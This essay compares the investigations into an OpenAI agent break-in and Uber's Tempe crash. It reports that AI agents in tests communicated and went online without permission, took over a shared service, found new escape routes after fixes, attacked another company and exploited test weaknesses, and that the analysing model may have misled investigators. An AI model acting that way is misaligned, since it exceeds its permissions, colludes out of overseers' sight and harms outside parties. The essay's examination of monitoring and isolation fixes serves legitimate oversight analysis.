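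There was far too much material for three investigators to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. The Tempe investigators did not need the car to interpret its own logs, but here the model analyzing the material had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

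The most important gap concerns how people responded to several early warnings listed in OpenAI's report. In late May one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to agents doing the same thing during an ExploitGym test, and the staff decided there was no need to stop it. OpenAI admits that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, but it has not fully explained why they didn't and says it is reviewing the matter separately. The NTSB asked that kind of question about Uber, and the answers became the main part of its criticism.

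#### What changed

OpenAI made its first repair in early July, before the break-in. Agents had overloaded the shared service and taken control of it, so OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the route they had used and erased their messages. It restarted the tests on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents had found another way onto the internet and were exchanging messages again. OpenAI had correctly explained how the agents got in, but the new tests still gave them impossible tasks and plenty of time to look for another way.

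After discovering its part in the break-in, OpenAI stopped the tests and shut down the main model and others derived from it. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company also promised to slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research systems. OpenAI's technical report describes wider monitoring of agents' written reasoning and stricter isolation for risky tests, with several independent barriers so that a single failure doesn't break the isolation. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

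OpenAI is also changing its training to discourage models from exploiting weaknesses in tests and from trusting messages that arrive through unofficial channels. These changes depend most on its explanation, and it has published the least evidence that they work. The closest thing to a test concerned instructions rather than training. In early experiments, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made a model over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside its task, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it tested the model that led the break-in.

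Surprisingly, none of the measures in OpenAI's plan is designed to find impossible tasks before a test begins. OpenAI says it is hard to ensure that every task can be solved, which is a good reason not to rely on such a measure alone. But both investigations found that impossible tasks played a large part, and removing the 198 unsolved tasks would be a simple way to test how large.

#### Who answered

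OpenAI published its account before any court had ordered it to, but officials were already demanding one. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states had joined in asking the company for answers. On August 24, two days before the reports came out, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena and accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

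According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, the coalition alleges that OpenAI's experimental model operated without adequate safeguards or oversight. Neither this allegation nor Alabama's accusation is a court finding.

The published explanations could help either side. OpenAI can point out that no agents were previously known to have attacked another company together in this way, and that these agents used previously unknown weaknesses. The states can point to the warnings in May and June. Knowing why the agents did it doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have expected something like it and stopped the tests.

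### Which repairs needed an explanation

Some repairs in both cases required almost no explanation, while others would have been impossible without one.

| Repair | What people had to know first | Published evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona suspends Uber's tests | That one of its cars had killed someone | None needed while the cars were off the road |
| Uber leaves Volvo's emergency braking on | That it had been off | Volvo's 20 simulations |
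| Uber's software keeps an object's history | How the software predicted movement | The new software's response to the recorded crash |
| OpenAI blocks the agents' first route | How they had got in | Agents found another route within about a day |
| OpenAI monitors agents' reasoning | That the reasoning revealed what they were doing | OpenAI's estimate that it would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in |
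| OpenAI changes its training | Why the agents kept looking for ways around restrictions | None so far |

In Tempe, the most useful explanation concerned the parts of the software that people had written. Engineers could read the rule that discarded an object's history and the rule that delayed braking, and they could change both without learning why the labels kept switching. Keeping a record of an object's past positions and braking in time make a car safer even if the software never identifies the object.

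OpenAI's engineers had no such rule to change. The tendency to get around restrictions came from training, and nobody can point to a line of code that contains it. The engineers could still confine the agents without explaining that tendency, and stronger barriers may well be enough for a laboratory test. Barriers would help less with an agent that needs internet access to do its job, so people need either an explanation good enough to change its behavior or a great deal of evidence that it now behaves differently.

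The investigators' independence also affected what they could explain. The NTSB had legal powers to demand evidence and could publish what it liked about Uber. METR took no payment, and it agreed on the seven questions with OpenAI, which asked for only one of them to be added. But OpenAI chose the period, provided about $400,000 of computing for the analysis, and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader asks for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", while another points out that OpenAI twice invited the researchers back for more data.

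METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. It says this affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB doesn't need an invitation to investigate, and US law prevents people from using its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, so companies have less reason to fear its conclusions. OpenAI's report has no such protection, and a company whose candid report is quoted against it in court may disclose less in the next one.
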